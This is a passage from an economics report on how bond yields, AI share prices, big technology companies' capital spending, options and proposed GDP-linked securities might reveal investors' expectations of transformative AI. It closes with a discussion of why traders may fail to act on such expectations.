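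They also controlled for three daily measures of other news: how far economic data differed from forecasts, how volatile investors expected the stock market to be, and how positive newspaper coverage of the economy was. Yields on longer bonds still fell significantly around the good-news releases.

Laboratories might also tend to release models near other events that move yields. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi reran the permutation test with random dates drawn only from Federal Reserve meetings, then did the same with big technology conferences, Treasury auctions and releases of inflation, employment and retail sales figures. The falls in long-term yields were still unusually large. If an unrelated cause explains them, none of these calendars or news measures captures it well.

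Yields also fell around good-news releases in each part of the period (2022–23, 2024 and 2025), though each part has only three to nine of these releases, too few to be convincing alone. Yields around the other releases rose in some parts and fell in others.

Even if the releases did cause yields to fall, investors may only have expected AI to hold down prices or weaken the job market a little, and so expected the Federal Reserve to set lower interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but these more modest expectations could also explain a fall of ten basis points.

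### Why doom or abundance cannot be the whole explanation

Yields would also fall if each release made doom or abundance seem less likely, since money would be worthless after either. Andrews and Farboodi check this explanation by applying the price-ratio test described earlier to pairs of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that pay out on the same date.

Suppose an ordinary 20-year bond yields 5 per cent and an inflation-linked one yields 2.5 per cent. If each makes a single payment of 100 dollars, with the second adjusted for inflation, they cost 37.70 and 61.00 dollars, and the ratio of their prices is 0.618. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of doom or abundance within 20 years from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, both prices rise by 5.6 per cent, so the ratio stays at 0.618.

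If investors instead cut their forecast of inflation by 0.1 percentage points a year, the ordinary bond gains about 1.9 per cent in value, the inflation-linked one does not change, and the ratio rises to 0.629. A change in the ratio therefore means something other than the odds of doom or abundance has changed.

Around the AI releases, the ratio hardly changed for short bonds but rose for long ones. The rise was marginally significant for nine-year bonds and more significant at longer maturities. Changes in the odds of doom or abundance therefore cannot fully explain the change in yields, at least in Andrews and Farboodi's model. But those odds may still have changed, because the test cannot detect a change that affects both prices equally.

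The direction of the change suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the long run, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because inflation-linked yields fell too. The ratio could also have risen because investors became less willing to own inflation-linked bonds, which are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries.

### How far beliefs would have to move

Andrews and Farboodi convert the fall in yields into a change in beliefs with a model that treats all investors as one person. They study forward yields on inflation-linked bonds over periods that start ten years from now and end 11 to 20 years from now. The model requires the change in one-year forward rates to follow a straight line from the starting point onwards, and in the data it roughly did so from ten years.

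In this model, lower expected growth or a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome reduces all these forward yields by the same amount, while greater uncertainty about the long-run growth rate reduces the most distant yields more. The forward yields fell by about the same amount at every distance, so Andrews and Farboodi think uncertainty played little part.

Yields fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, relative to the average change over all dates in the period. Only 1.3 per cent of the random sets of dates produced a larger fall. Under the Ramsey rule, the change in yields equals the change in the yearly hazard plus γ times the change in expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi set γ at 2. With that value, expected yearly growth fell by 0.049 points if the hazard stayed the same, and the hazard fell by 0.098 points if expected growth stayed the same.

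Many other combinations of changes in expected growth and the hazard would also fit. For example, investors could have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points a year while lowering their estimate of the hazard by 0.198 points. The estimate therefore does not show that the releases made investors more pessimistic about growth.

These amounts are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent a year to about half a per cent. If the hazard alone had changed, it would have fallen by 2.93 points. A hazard cannot go below zero, so investors would have had to start with one of at least 2.93 per cent a year, which means a 59 per cent chance of doom or abundance within 30 years. They could have started with a lower figure only if other news had pushed the hazard back up between releases.

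Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates are surprisingly large and the model is unrealistic, so they also consider other possibilities. AI's gains may go to people who save them or who do not set the price of safe bonds. AI may also make public debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue.

### Yields rise after open-weight releases

The four laboratories that Andrews and Farboodi studied keep their main models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models to the analysis and found that yields moved in the opposite direction when these models were released.

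The sample has 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, released between November 2022 and August 2025. Most of the open-weight models come from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, but Google and OpenAI released a few. The table shows how far Treasury yields moved, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, compared with their usual trend.

| Length of bond | Closed models | Open-weight models | Gap |
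|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 20 years | −17.7 | +12.3 | 30.0 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

When Björkegren pools all the releases, the effect on yields is close to zero. That would make the size of the effects less puzzling, because beliefs would not have had to move so far in one direction. Inflation-linked yields show the same pattern, but the gap for 30-year bonds is only 15 to 18 basis points. Expected inflation rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones, which accounts for some of the difference in ordinary yields.

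The gap between the two kinds of release is more robust than the rise after open-weight releases. The gap remains when Björkegren controls for other news or changes the length of the window, although it is smaller when the window is only five days on each side. In several of these checks, the rise after open-weight releases is harder to distinguish from the normal trend.

Open-weight models also tend to perform less well than closed ones, and Chinese companies make many of them. Björkegren tested whether yields responded differently to better models, to models closer to the best available, or to Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models, but none of these explained the gap between open-weight and closed models. Whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later made no consistent difference either, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, though the samples differ. Among closed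 models alone, yields seemed to fall more when the forecast moved earlier, but the estimate was very imprecise.

Open-weight models might raise interest rates because they let more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies borrow to do so. Investors might also expect open-weight models to spread the gains from AI more widely. Björkegren mentions both ideas but has no direct evidence for either, and acknowledges that other influences on yields may have coincided with the release dates.

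Open and closed models use similar technology, so if the difference in how yields move after their releases is real, investors are responding to more than progress in AI capability. But the difference could be due to chance. In that case, the fall after closed releases could be too, since much of the evidence for both comes from the same few years of bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi partly checked this by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

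### How the finding has changed

Andrews and Farboodi published the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* in July 2025 and have since changed its sample, method and conclusions.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Five, including DeepSeek | Five, including DeepSeek | Four |
| Period | 2023–24 | 2023–24 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Release dates analysed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
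| How they summarised yields | Simple average | Mainly the median | Regression |
| Fall in yearly chance of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.21 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

Between the first and latest versions of the paper, the estimated change in beliefs per release roughly halved while the number of releases doubled, so the total is still about 3 percentage points. Not all of the reduction comes from the new releases, because the bonds used to estimate beliefs also changed. The first version used ordinary Treasuries with maturities of up to ten years, and the latest uses inflation-linked bonds with maturities of up to twenty.

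Some release dates also changed. The first version dated Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, and the latest uses 30 January 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was released. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024. Researchers have to choose which announcement counts as the release, and a different choice moves the window by several weeks.

In the first version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields moved by ordinary amounts around model releases but tended to fall. They had expected unusually large movements in no particular direction, since some models would impress investors and others disappoint them. If investors use information well, surprises should go both ways, so a long run of falls suggests that they kept making the same mistake, that these two years were unusual, or that something else was lowering yields.

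Andrews and Farboodi have also become more cautious in interpreting the fall in yields. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. In September 2025, they added evidence from Metaculus that some aspects of AI progress had positively surprised forecasters, which made disappointment with the technology a less likely explanation. In the July 2026 version, they leave open whether expected growth rose or fell. An MIT Sloan article on the earlier work mistakenly reported that bond prices fell when new models came out; prices rose, since yields fell.

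In a partly independent check, Christensen and Rudebusch conclude from their own event study that AI news does not explain the rise in the natural rate since 2020. That fits Andrews and Farboodi's result, because news that lowers yields cannot explain a rise. But the comparison is loose, because the natural rate is a short-term real rate, while Andrews and Farboodi study whole yields, which include the term premium.

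None of these three studies covers a model released in 2026. Those releases would make a fairer test, because researchers could use the laboratories, windows and forecast question that Andrews and Farboodi have already published, rather than adjust them after seeing the result. The effect of the releases would still be hard to isolate, because oil prices and expectations about the Federal Reserve also moved yields a good deal that year.

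## Stocks, corporate investment and claims on economic growth

AI companies' profits depend directly on AI, unlike the payments on government bonds, but their share prices are still hard to read as a measure of what investors expect of AI. A share price depends on how large future profits will be, how heavily investors discount them and which companies receive them, and AI could change all three. The shares are expensive, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the price of the S&P 500 as a whole in May 2026 at about 94 times its yearly dividends. Share prices did not clearly react to new AI models, and even a clear reaction would have been hard to interpret.

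### Faster growth can make shares cheaper

If a share's dividend grows at a constant rate forever, its price is:

price = D / (r − g)

D is next year's dividend, r is the rate at which investors discount future dividends, and g is the growth rate of dividends. Faster growth raises g, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises r. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and we ignore risk, we can replace r with ρ + γg:

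price = D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Suppose time preference, ρ, is 3 per cent and economic growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If γ is 0.5, the price rises from 50 to 67 times the dividend. If γ is 2, the price falls from 20 to 17 times the dividend. If γ is 1, the price is 33 times the dividend at any growth rate.

Whether faster expected growth raises or lowers share prices depends on how willing people are to shift their consumption from one year to another. If they are willing (γ below 1), they hold on to their shares to collect the larger future dividends, and the price rises. If they are less willing (γ above 1), they try to sell shares so they can spend some of their future wealth now, and the price falls until enough of them would rather keep their shares. With explosive growth of 30 per cent a year and γ at 2, shares would sell for only three times their annual dividends. With γ at 0.5, dividends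 would grow faster than investors discounted them, and the formula would give no finite price.

Economists have not settled which case is realistic. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually assume people are unwilling to shift consumption over time, while asset-pricing economists usually assume the opposite. News of faster growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the reciprocal of γ) is below one, but their draft mistakenly says above one. This contradicts their own example, in which they cite an estimate of 0.1 from mortgage data and correctly conclude that it would make share prices fall strongly on such news.

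The discount rate for shares also includes the equity premium, which doesn't have to move with safe interest rates. In Maresca's 2026 model, for example, investors discount shares more heavily even though bond yields are low.

A risk of extinction lowers both share and bond prices. With γ at 1 in the example above, an extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year cuts the share price from 33 to 25 times the dividend. On the standard theory, hopes of growth and fears of extinction both raise bond yields, but their effects on share prices can cancel out.

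### Which companies would profit

Publicly traded companies may not be the ones that profit from transformative AI. Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI was not publicly traded, so investors could have expected it to transform the economy within a year without that expectation affecting any share index. OpenAI had also promised at the time to cap its investors' profits, and a government might seize a company that developed transformative AI. Some of the companies that will profit most may not exist yet.

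A listed AI company can also become more valuable because investors expect it to take customers from its rivals, even if the outlook for the economy hasn't changed. Or investors may be wrong. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that AI shares are in the last stage of a bubble and that the technology's effect on productivity will disappoint. In Caballero's model, though, even overpriced shares can help produce some of the growth investors expect.

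### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares could also reflect fear of AI. An office worker who expects AI to take her job may buy shares in AI companies because they will do well in the future where she needs the money. She may pay far more for them than their average payout would justify.

Chen models this motive. According to the paper's preface, an AI system generated everything except the preface and most of an appendix describing the process, using a specification and a set of tests that Chen supplied. Chen then corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen also acknowledges in the preface that one result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The pricing model is more reliable. It adapts a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, and its price for non-AI shares is easy to reproduce by hand.

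In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. This is a much smaller change than transformative AI as defined in this report. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25 per cent less than before. The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies, which are not open to investment by the household. It can buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends more than triple.

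Chen sets γ at 4, so a 25 per cent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the household. The table shows the resulting prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

| Chance of a singularity per year | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, if one singularity in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

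A chance of 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over thirty years, makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because the insurance that AI shares provide is useless if nobody survives to collect.

We can measure how much of the price comes from fear by letting the household keep its full share of consumption after a singularity and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The household's consumption then rises by half, and an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much to it as before. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares sell for about 9 times dividends instead of 26.5. The companies' prospects are the same in both versions, so the difference in price comes from the household's fear rather than from optimism about AI.

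Chen's evidence that this happens in real markets is weak. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But faster profit growth could explain much of the difference, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same companies. A better test would be whether people whose jobs are exposed to AI buy more AI shares than people with secure jobs.

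### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter study AI companies' spending rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together made $155 billion of capital investments in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. None of the companies has published a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter use their own estimate of $1,090 billion. They then ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

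In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as many data centres. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the five companies began with 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor B at the start of that period, the spending has to cover a year's wear on the old capital, the expansion to B times as much, and three years' wear on the larger amount:

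2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

Solving this gives B = 2.7, so the companies are spending as if AI had made their AI operations 2.7 times as productive. The result depends partly on the estimate for 2027. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, B would be about 2.4.

AI makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy at the start, so even this large jump adds only about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. To get more growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

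| Their name for the scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

Only the 5 per cent figure comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent chances to represent maximum uncertainty, and justify this partly with Metaculus forecasts and surveys of AI researchers. The larger figures are therefore not independent evidence of what companies believe. Even the most extreme scenario falls far short of the 30 per cent yearly growth that Chow and colleagues use to define aligned transformative AI.

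Wachter and Wachter also use share prices to estimate that growth will eventually average about 7 per cent a year. They add an assumed equity premium of 5 percentage points to a real bond yield of 2.7 per cent, round the total to 8 per cent, and subtract the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1 per cent, which leaves dividend growth of 7 per cent. If the true premium were 4 points, the growth estimate would be a point lower. They attribute this growth to the AI sector alone, although the index includes banks, drug makers and supermarkets. The estimate for any given date is very uncertain. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 per cent to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80 per cent of simulations range from 5 to 58 per cent.

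Later in the paper, they set γ's counterpart in their model so that people are neither especially willing nor especially unwilling to shift consumption over time. The price of a claim on all future consumption is then 49.5 times current consumption whatever the chance of an AI boom, so this ratio can't be used to infer expected growth. They calculate that the safe real rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, because the growth would come in rare and unpredictable jumps. If so, investors could expect fast growth on average while bond yields rose only slightly.

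The method assumes that the companies' investment decisions are well informed. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* objects that the beliefs that would justify the spending may be false. Wachter and Wachter accept this and cite the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. Competing companies may also overbuild because each expects to win. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it will be the only survivor, and get productivity gains ranging from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. They add that cautious managers could instead be investing too little, which would make the estimate too low.

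A company's revenue can also grow without an equal rise in the country's output. An AI company can recoup the cost of a data centre by taking advertising from newspapers or work from other firms. Wachter and Wachter hold the output of the rest of the economy fixed, so if AI companies mostly take business from others, GDP will grow by less than the model predicts. The spending is good evidence that a few executives expect AI to be very profitable, but much weaker evidence that investors expect it to transform the economy.

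### What options could add

A share price reflects an average of the share's possible future values, so a safe company and a long shot can have the same price. Suppose one share will certainly be worth 100 dollars in three years. Another has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 1,050 dollars and will otherwise be worth 50. Ignoring interest and attitudes to risk, both should cost 100 dollars today.

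Option prices can distinguish the safe share from the long shot. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on a given date. The right to buy at 300 dollars is worthless for the safe share but worth 37.50 dollars for the long shot, because it has a 5 per cent chance of paying 750 dollars. The right to buy the long shot at 310 dollars is worth 37 dollars. A trader who buys the first option and sells the second pays 50 cents for a bet that returns 10 dollars if the share soars. The bet costs 5 cents per dollar of payout, which matches the 5 per cent chance.

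An economist who repeats this for many strike prices can estimate the probability of each outcome covered by traded options. If investors thought there was a small chance of enormous gains from AI, options that pay only when AI shares rise to several times their current price should be expensive. These are still risk-neutral probabilities, so they depend on how much investors would value a dollar in an AI boom, and economists cannot use them to estimate the chance of extinction.

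Exchange-traded options also expire fairly soon, usually within about three years for single American companies and about five for the S&P 500. Banks sell longer ones privately, but outsiders seldom see the prices. Few people trade options with strike prices many times the current share price, so economists have to guess how investors would price the most extreme outcomes by extrapolating from milder ones. Options could therefore help show whether investors expect an AI boom by 2030, but they are little use for the 2040s.

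### Shares in a whole economy

Investors would not have to guess which companies will win if they could buy a security whose payments rose with national output. In 1993 the economist Robert Shiller proposed markets in such claims, which he called macro markets. In *The Case for Trills*, Kamstra and Shiller suggest that the US government sell a security called a trill, which would pay one trillionth of GDP every year. Shiller put one year's payment at US$15.09 on an American trill and C$1.72 on a Canadian one, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills* (2013).

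A trill's price alone, like a share price, would not reveal expected growth, because it also depends on the discount rate. Aleph Blog values a trill at about 1,400 dollars with a discount rate of 4.4 per cent a year, but at only 400 with a rate of 7 per cent. With a first payment of about 15 dollars, both prices are consistent with GDP growth of around 3.3 per cent before adjusting for inflation. Someone who saw a price of 400 dollars and wrongly assumed a discount rate of 4.4 per cent would conclude that investors expected growth of only 0.6 per cent.

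Comparing an output-linked bond with an inflation-linked one largely solves this. Suppose the government sells two bonds that each make a single payment in thirty years. One pays 100 dollars, adjusted for inflation. The other pays 100 dollars, adjusted for inflation and multiplied by G, the number of times larger real GDP is by then. Using the stochastic discount factor M from earlier, the ratio of their prices is:

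price of output-linked bond / price of inflation-linked bond = E[M × G] / E[M]

If everyone knows that growth will be 2 per cent a year, G is 1.81. The inflation-linked bond costs 41.20 dollars at a real yield of 3 per cent and the output-linked one costs 74.63, so the ratio of their prices is also 1.81. The thirtieth root of that ratio is 1.02, which corresponds to growth of 2 per cent a year. The chance of extinction cancels out, as in the price-ratio test that Andrews and Farboodi use, so the ratio could separate expected growth from fear of extinction. The risk that the government defaults would mostly cancel out too. With pairs of bonds of different lengths, economists could also estimate when investors expected growth to speed up.

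The ratio equals expected growth only if a dollar is worth the same however much the economy grows. Otherwise it includes a risk premium, which could be very large for transformative AI. Suppose GDP has a 10 per cent chance of becoming 20 times larger in thirty years, roughly the result of twenty years of 2 per cent growth followed by ten years of 30 per cent growth, and otherwise grows at 2 per cent a year. On average, GDP then becomes 3.63 times larger, equivalent to growth of 4.4 per cent a year.

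| Value of a dollar to bondholders if the AI boom happens | Price ratio | Yearly growth it seems to imply |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much, because AI has taken their jobs | 5.12 | 5.6% |
| The same | 3.63 | 4.4% |
| Less, because their consumption rises with GDP (γ = 1) | 1.99 | 2.3% |
| Less, because their consumption rises with GDP (γ = 2) | 1.83 | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, a one-in-ten chance of the biggest boom in history hardly affects the ratio, because buyers who will be rich in the boom won't pay extra for a bond that makes them even richer. The ratio would be a much better measure of widespread confidence in modest growth than of a small chance of explosive growth.

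Nobody can try this yet, because no large rich country has issued trills or a regular series of output-linked bonds. The closest securities are GDP warrants, which Argentina in 2005, Greece in 2012 and Ukraine in 2015 gave to creditors who accepted less than they were owed. These pay only if growth or output passes a threshold, and their prices depend heavily on whether investors trust the government to pay. Their prices also depend on how the government measures growth, and Argentina lost a London court case over this in 2023.

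*Macro markets and financial security* attributes the lack of macro markets to start-up costs, the difficulty of enforcing contracts and investors' focus on short-term returns. In their online post, Chow and colleagues called for GDP-linked bonds, GDP swaps (contracts in which two parties exchange payments according to growth) and prediction markets on GDP. They wanted people to trade these with real money because they doubt that forecasting sites that don't use real money process information as efficiently as financial markets do.

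## Why traders act on what they expect of AI, and what holds them back

A trader makes money by noticing something others have missed and buying or selling before they notice it. If she works out in March that AI laboratories will need twice as many memory chips by December, she can buy a chipmaker's shares and sell them once the orders become public. If she is often right, investors give her more money to trade with, and her opinions affect prices more.

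Whoever writes a survey or prediction-market contract chooses the question. A contract on whether an AI system will pass a named test by 2030 rewards people for studying that test, even if the test turns out to have little to do with the economy. A bond or share trader can ignore the test and study electricity supply, export controls or anything else she thinks will move prices. The price of a bond or share therefore reflects whatever its traders think matters most. But the price is a single number, and an outsider can't tell how much of it comes from expectations about AI.

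Traders also prefer forecasts that can earn a profit soon. A good forecast of chip orders can do so within months, but even the best estimate of the chance of transformative AI in the 2040s may earn nothing for many years.

### Scattered knowledge and active traders

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and users around the world use less of it without knowing why. In the same way, an engineer who has watched AI models improve and a contractor who wires data centres can each trade on what they know, and share prices combine their knowledge.

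Hayek was writing about the knowledge people gain from their own work and surroundings. Many people have such knowledge about chip orders, but nobody has it about consumption in 2050. His argument therefore gives more support for using chipmakers' share prices to forecast AI than for using the 30-year bond yield.

Prices can be accurate even if most traders are careless. Robert Forsythe and colleagues studied a small market at the University of Iowa on the 1988 US presidential election, where people tended to buy contracts on the candidate they supported. About one trader in ten regularly offered to buy or sell close to the going price. These marginal traders showed little bias towards their own candidate and earned nearly 10 per cent on average, while the others roughly broke even. The market's final forecast of the vote was almost exactly right.

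Small sums could move that market, and everyone was paid within months. By contrast, Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries. An active minority trying to correct long-term yields would need far more money and patience than the traders in Iowa needed.

Some critics of their argument doubted that such a minority existed. They thought hardly anyone at a trading firm had ever estimated the chance of transformative AI, so prices could not reflect an estimate. The objection was reasonable in early 2023, but it is weaker now that firms like PIMCO publish research on AI and interest rates. Traders who have thought about AI may still not control enough money to affect the price of a thirty-year bond.

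A related objection is that rates will stay low until tens of millions of households change how much they save. But on the standard theory, rates will rise when growth takes off, even if households did not foresee it, and a trader can profit if this happens before her bond matures. The objection is much stronger if AI kills everyone without warning, because rates might then never rise, or if the trader has to close her position before the boom begins.

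### A bet against a thirty-year bond

Chow and colleagues argued that anyone who thought markets were wrong about AI should bet on higher real rates. They estimated that if yields rose by three percentage points, bonds with more than ten years to maturity would lose about $1 trillion in value. They thought professional investors would probably have noticed a mistake that large. They also calculated that one fund of long inflation-linked bonds would lose 60 per cent. They did not account for the fact that a bond's price falls more slowly as its yield climbs, so the loss would be closer to 45 per cent.

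Suppose a 30-year inflation-linked bond costs $100 and pays $3 of interest a year, a real yield of 3 per cent. All amounts are in today's purchasing power. Someone who expects AI soon can short the bond by borrowing it, selling it and later buying one back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference.

If the real yield rises to 5 per cent after five years, the bond has 25 years left and its price is 71.80 dollars. She gains 28.20 dollars on the price. Each year she has to pay the lender the 3 dollars of interest, plus a fee for borrowing the bond. If the fee is 50 cents a year and the cash from the sale earns 2 per cent above inflation, the position costs her 1.50 dollars a year, or 7.50 over the five years. Her profit is about 20.70 dollars.

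Now suppose she is right about AI but ten years early, so the yield reaches 5 per cent in year 15 instead of year 5.

| What happens | Gain on the price | Carrying cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield reaches 5% in year 5 | 28.20 | 7.50 | +20.70 |
| Yield reaches 5% in year 15, and she has kept the same bond short | 20.80 | 22.50 | −1.70 |
| Yield reaches 5% in year 15, and she has switched to a new 30-year bond every five years | 28.20 | 22.50 | +5.70 |
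| Yield stays at 3%, and she gives up after ten years | 0 | 15.00 | −15.00 |

The third row is better than the second because a longer bond loses more value when yields rise. Even so, a profit of 5.70 dollars after fifteen years is a small reward for correctly predicting transformative AI.

She expects a profit only if she sees a better than 27 per cent chance that yields will rise to 5 per cent, assuming that they otherwise stay where they are and that she closes the bet after five years whatever happens. That chance depends on what other investors come to believe, as well as on AI itself. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the yield would reach 5 per cent only if investors came to see about a 40 per cent chance of money becoming worthless in the bond's remaining 25 years. She could be quite sure that AI will transform the economy in the 2030s and still doubt that bond buyers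 will agree with her by 2031.

People who took the advice in 2023 would probably have made money, because the rise in the 30-year real yield between the end of 2022 and August 2026 would have cut the price of a bond like this one by about a quarter. But much of that rise may have been unrelated to AI.

### Costs, lenders and impatient clients

Small investors may face much higher fees. One investor who looked into the trade in early 2023 found that borrowing shares in a fund of long inflation-linked bonds cost between 4 and 6.4 per cent a year. At a 5 per cent fee, the carrying cost over five years would be 30 dollars, more than the gain from a two-point rise in yields. The same investor then spent almost two months trying to sell a futures contract on interest rates in December 2032, but found hardly anyone willing to trade.

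Traders sometimes cannot correct a price even when they can tell it is wrong without forecasting anything. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its maker of handheld computers, and planned to give its own shareholders the rest, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. On 2 March, Palm closed at 95.06 dollars and 3Com at 81.81. At that price, the owner of one 3Com share would soon receive Palm shares worth over 140 dollars, so one of the two prices had to be wrong. But traders could not borrow enough Palm shares to sell, and the gap lasted for weeks.

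Few professionals can wait as long as the bet on AI might require. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Clients can't easily tell whether a fund manager's reasoning is sound, so they judge the manager by recent results. If a wrong price moves even further from the right one, the manager loses money and clients withdraw theirs, so the fund has to shrink the bet just when it has become more attractive.

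Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose the woman in the example puts up only 20 dollars of her own money as collateral for each 100 dollars of bonds. A two-point rise in yields doubles her money. But if the yield first falls from 3 to 2 per cent, the bond's price rises to 122.40 dollars and she loses more than she put up. Long before that, her lender will make a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If she can't meet it, the lender closes the position, and she gets nothing when yields eventually rise.

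The trader's profit may also come when she has less use for it. If yields rise because of an AI boom that halves the value of a dollar to her, she needs a 42 per cent chance of success instead of 27 per cent. If yields rise because extinction looks likely, she may have only a short time to spend the money. Money staked in long-running prediction markets is similarly tied up.

### "Are you short the market?"

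The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who fear extinction from AI whether they are short the market. If they expect a catastrophe that investors haven't noticed, they seem to be turning down a chance to get rich. Not betting could mean that they don't fully believe what they say.

Their usual answer is that no good trade exists. A bet against shares pays only if prices fall while people are still alive to collect. Shares could easily soar for years because AI is profitable, then become worthless on the day everyone dies. Even some warning might not make the bet worthwhile. If investors take fright only a week before the end, a billion dollars will arrive too late to fund research that might have prevented the disaster, and the winner will have little time to enjoy the money.

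Chow and colleagues reply that this excuse depends on believing both that AI will go from harmless to deadly very quickly and that markets are bad at forecasting. Someone who expects years of obvious upheaval first has less of an excuse, since bond yields should react during those years. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds, so at least one prominent believer did make the bet.

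They also suggest borrowing, which works even if market prices never come to reflect the trader's view. Suppose someone expects the same income next year but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone will be dead by then. If she borrows 10 dollars at zero interest, she expects to repay only 5. She should want to borrow at any rate below 100 per cent, and she could spend the money on preventing the disaster.

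In practice, lenders charge private borrowers more than they charge the government, and most people can borrow for decades only through a mortgage. The benefit can also be surprisingly small. Take a woman with 5 million dollars to spend over fifty years, who learns that there is an even chance of the world ending in five. With logarithmic utility and no interest, her best plan is to spend about 182,000 dollars a year for five years and 91,000 a year after that, instead of 100,000 throughout. But the change is worth only as much to her as a 3 per cent rise in spending, and interest on a loan could easily use that up. A lack of extravagance is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't believe in the danger. (Some people have arranged private bets on extinction in which the believer gets paid first.)

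People who expect AI to make the world rich can act on that belief more easily, by buying shares in companies that supply the AI industry or by working for an AI laboratory that pays them partly in shares. Both are bets on AI, but neither has much direct effect on the price of thirty-year bonds.

### Fast and slow reactions

Investors have sometimes worked things out quickly. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on 28 January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell by about 12 per cent that day, while shares in the other main contractors fell by around 3 per cent. An official commission took months to confirm that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed. Chow and colleagues cite this case and one from 1954, when shares in lithium producers rose 461 per cent after hydrogen bomb tests. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND,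 correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium, and his superiors suppressed his paper.

In both cases, a few people with technical knowledge could act on it by trading one company's shares, without waiting decades to be paid. People picked these examples because the market was right, so the examples are also weak evidence of how often markets are right.

Markets did less well at anticipating the effects of the coronavirus pandemic. China closed off the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The S&P 500 closed at 3,326 on the day of the lockdown and rose to a record 3,386 on 19 February. It then fell by 34 per cent, to 2,237 on 23 March. Anyone who sold shares in January because of the public news could have bought them back two months later for about a third less.

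Some bond investors seem to have worried about Covid-19 sooner, since the yield on 10-year Treasuries fell from 1.92 per cent at the end of December 2019 to 1.51 per cent at the end of January 2020. Share investors might also have had good reason to expect China to contain the disease, as governments had contained SARS in 2003. Still, they took a few weeks to react even though doctors had warned of pandemics for decades and there were many past examples. That delay makes it easier to believe that investors could take years to react to transformative AI, which has no close precedent.

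### A fund built on short timelines

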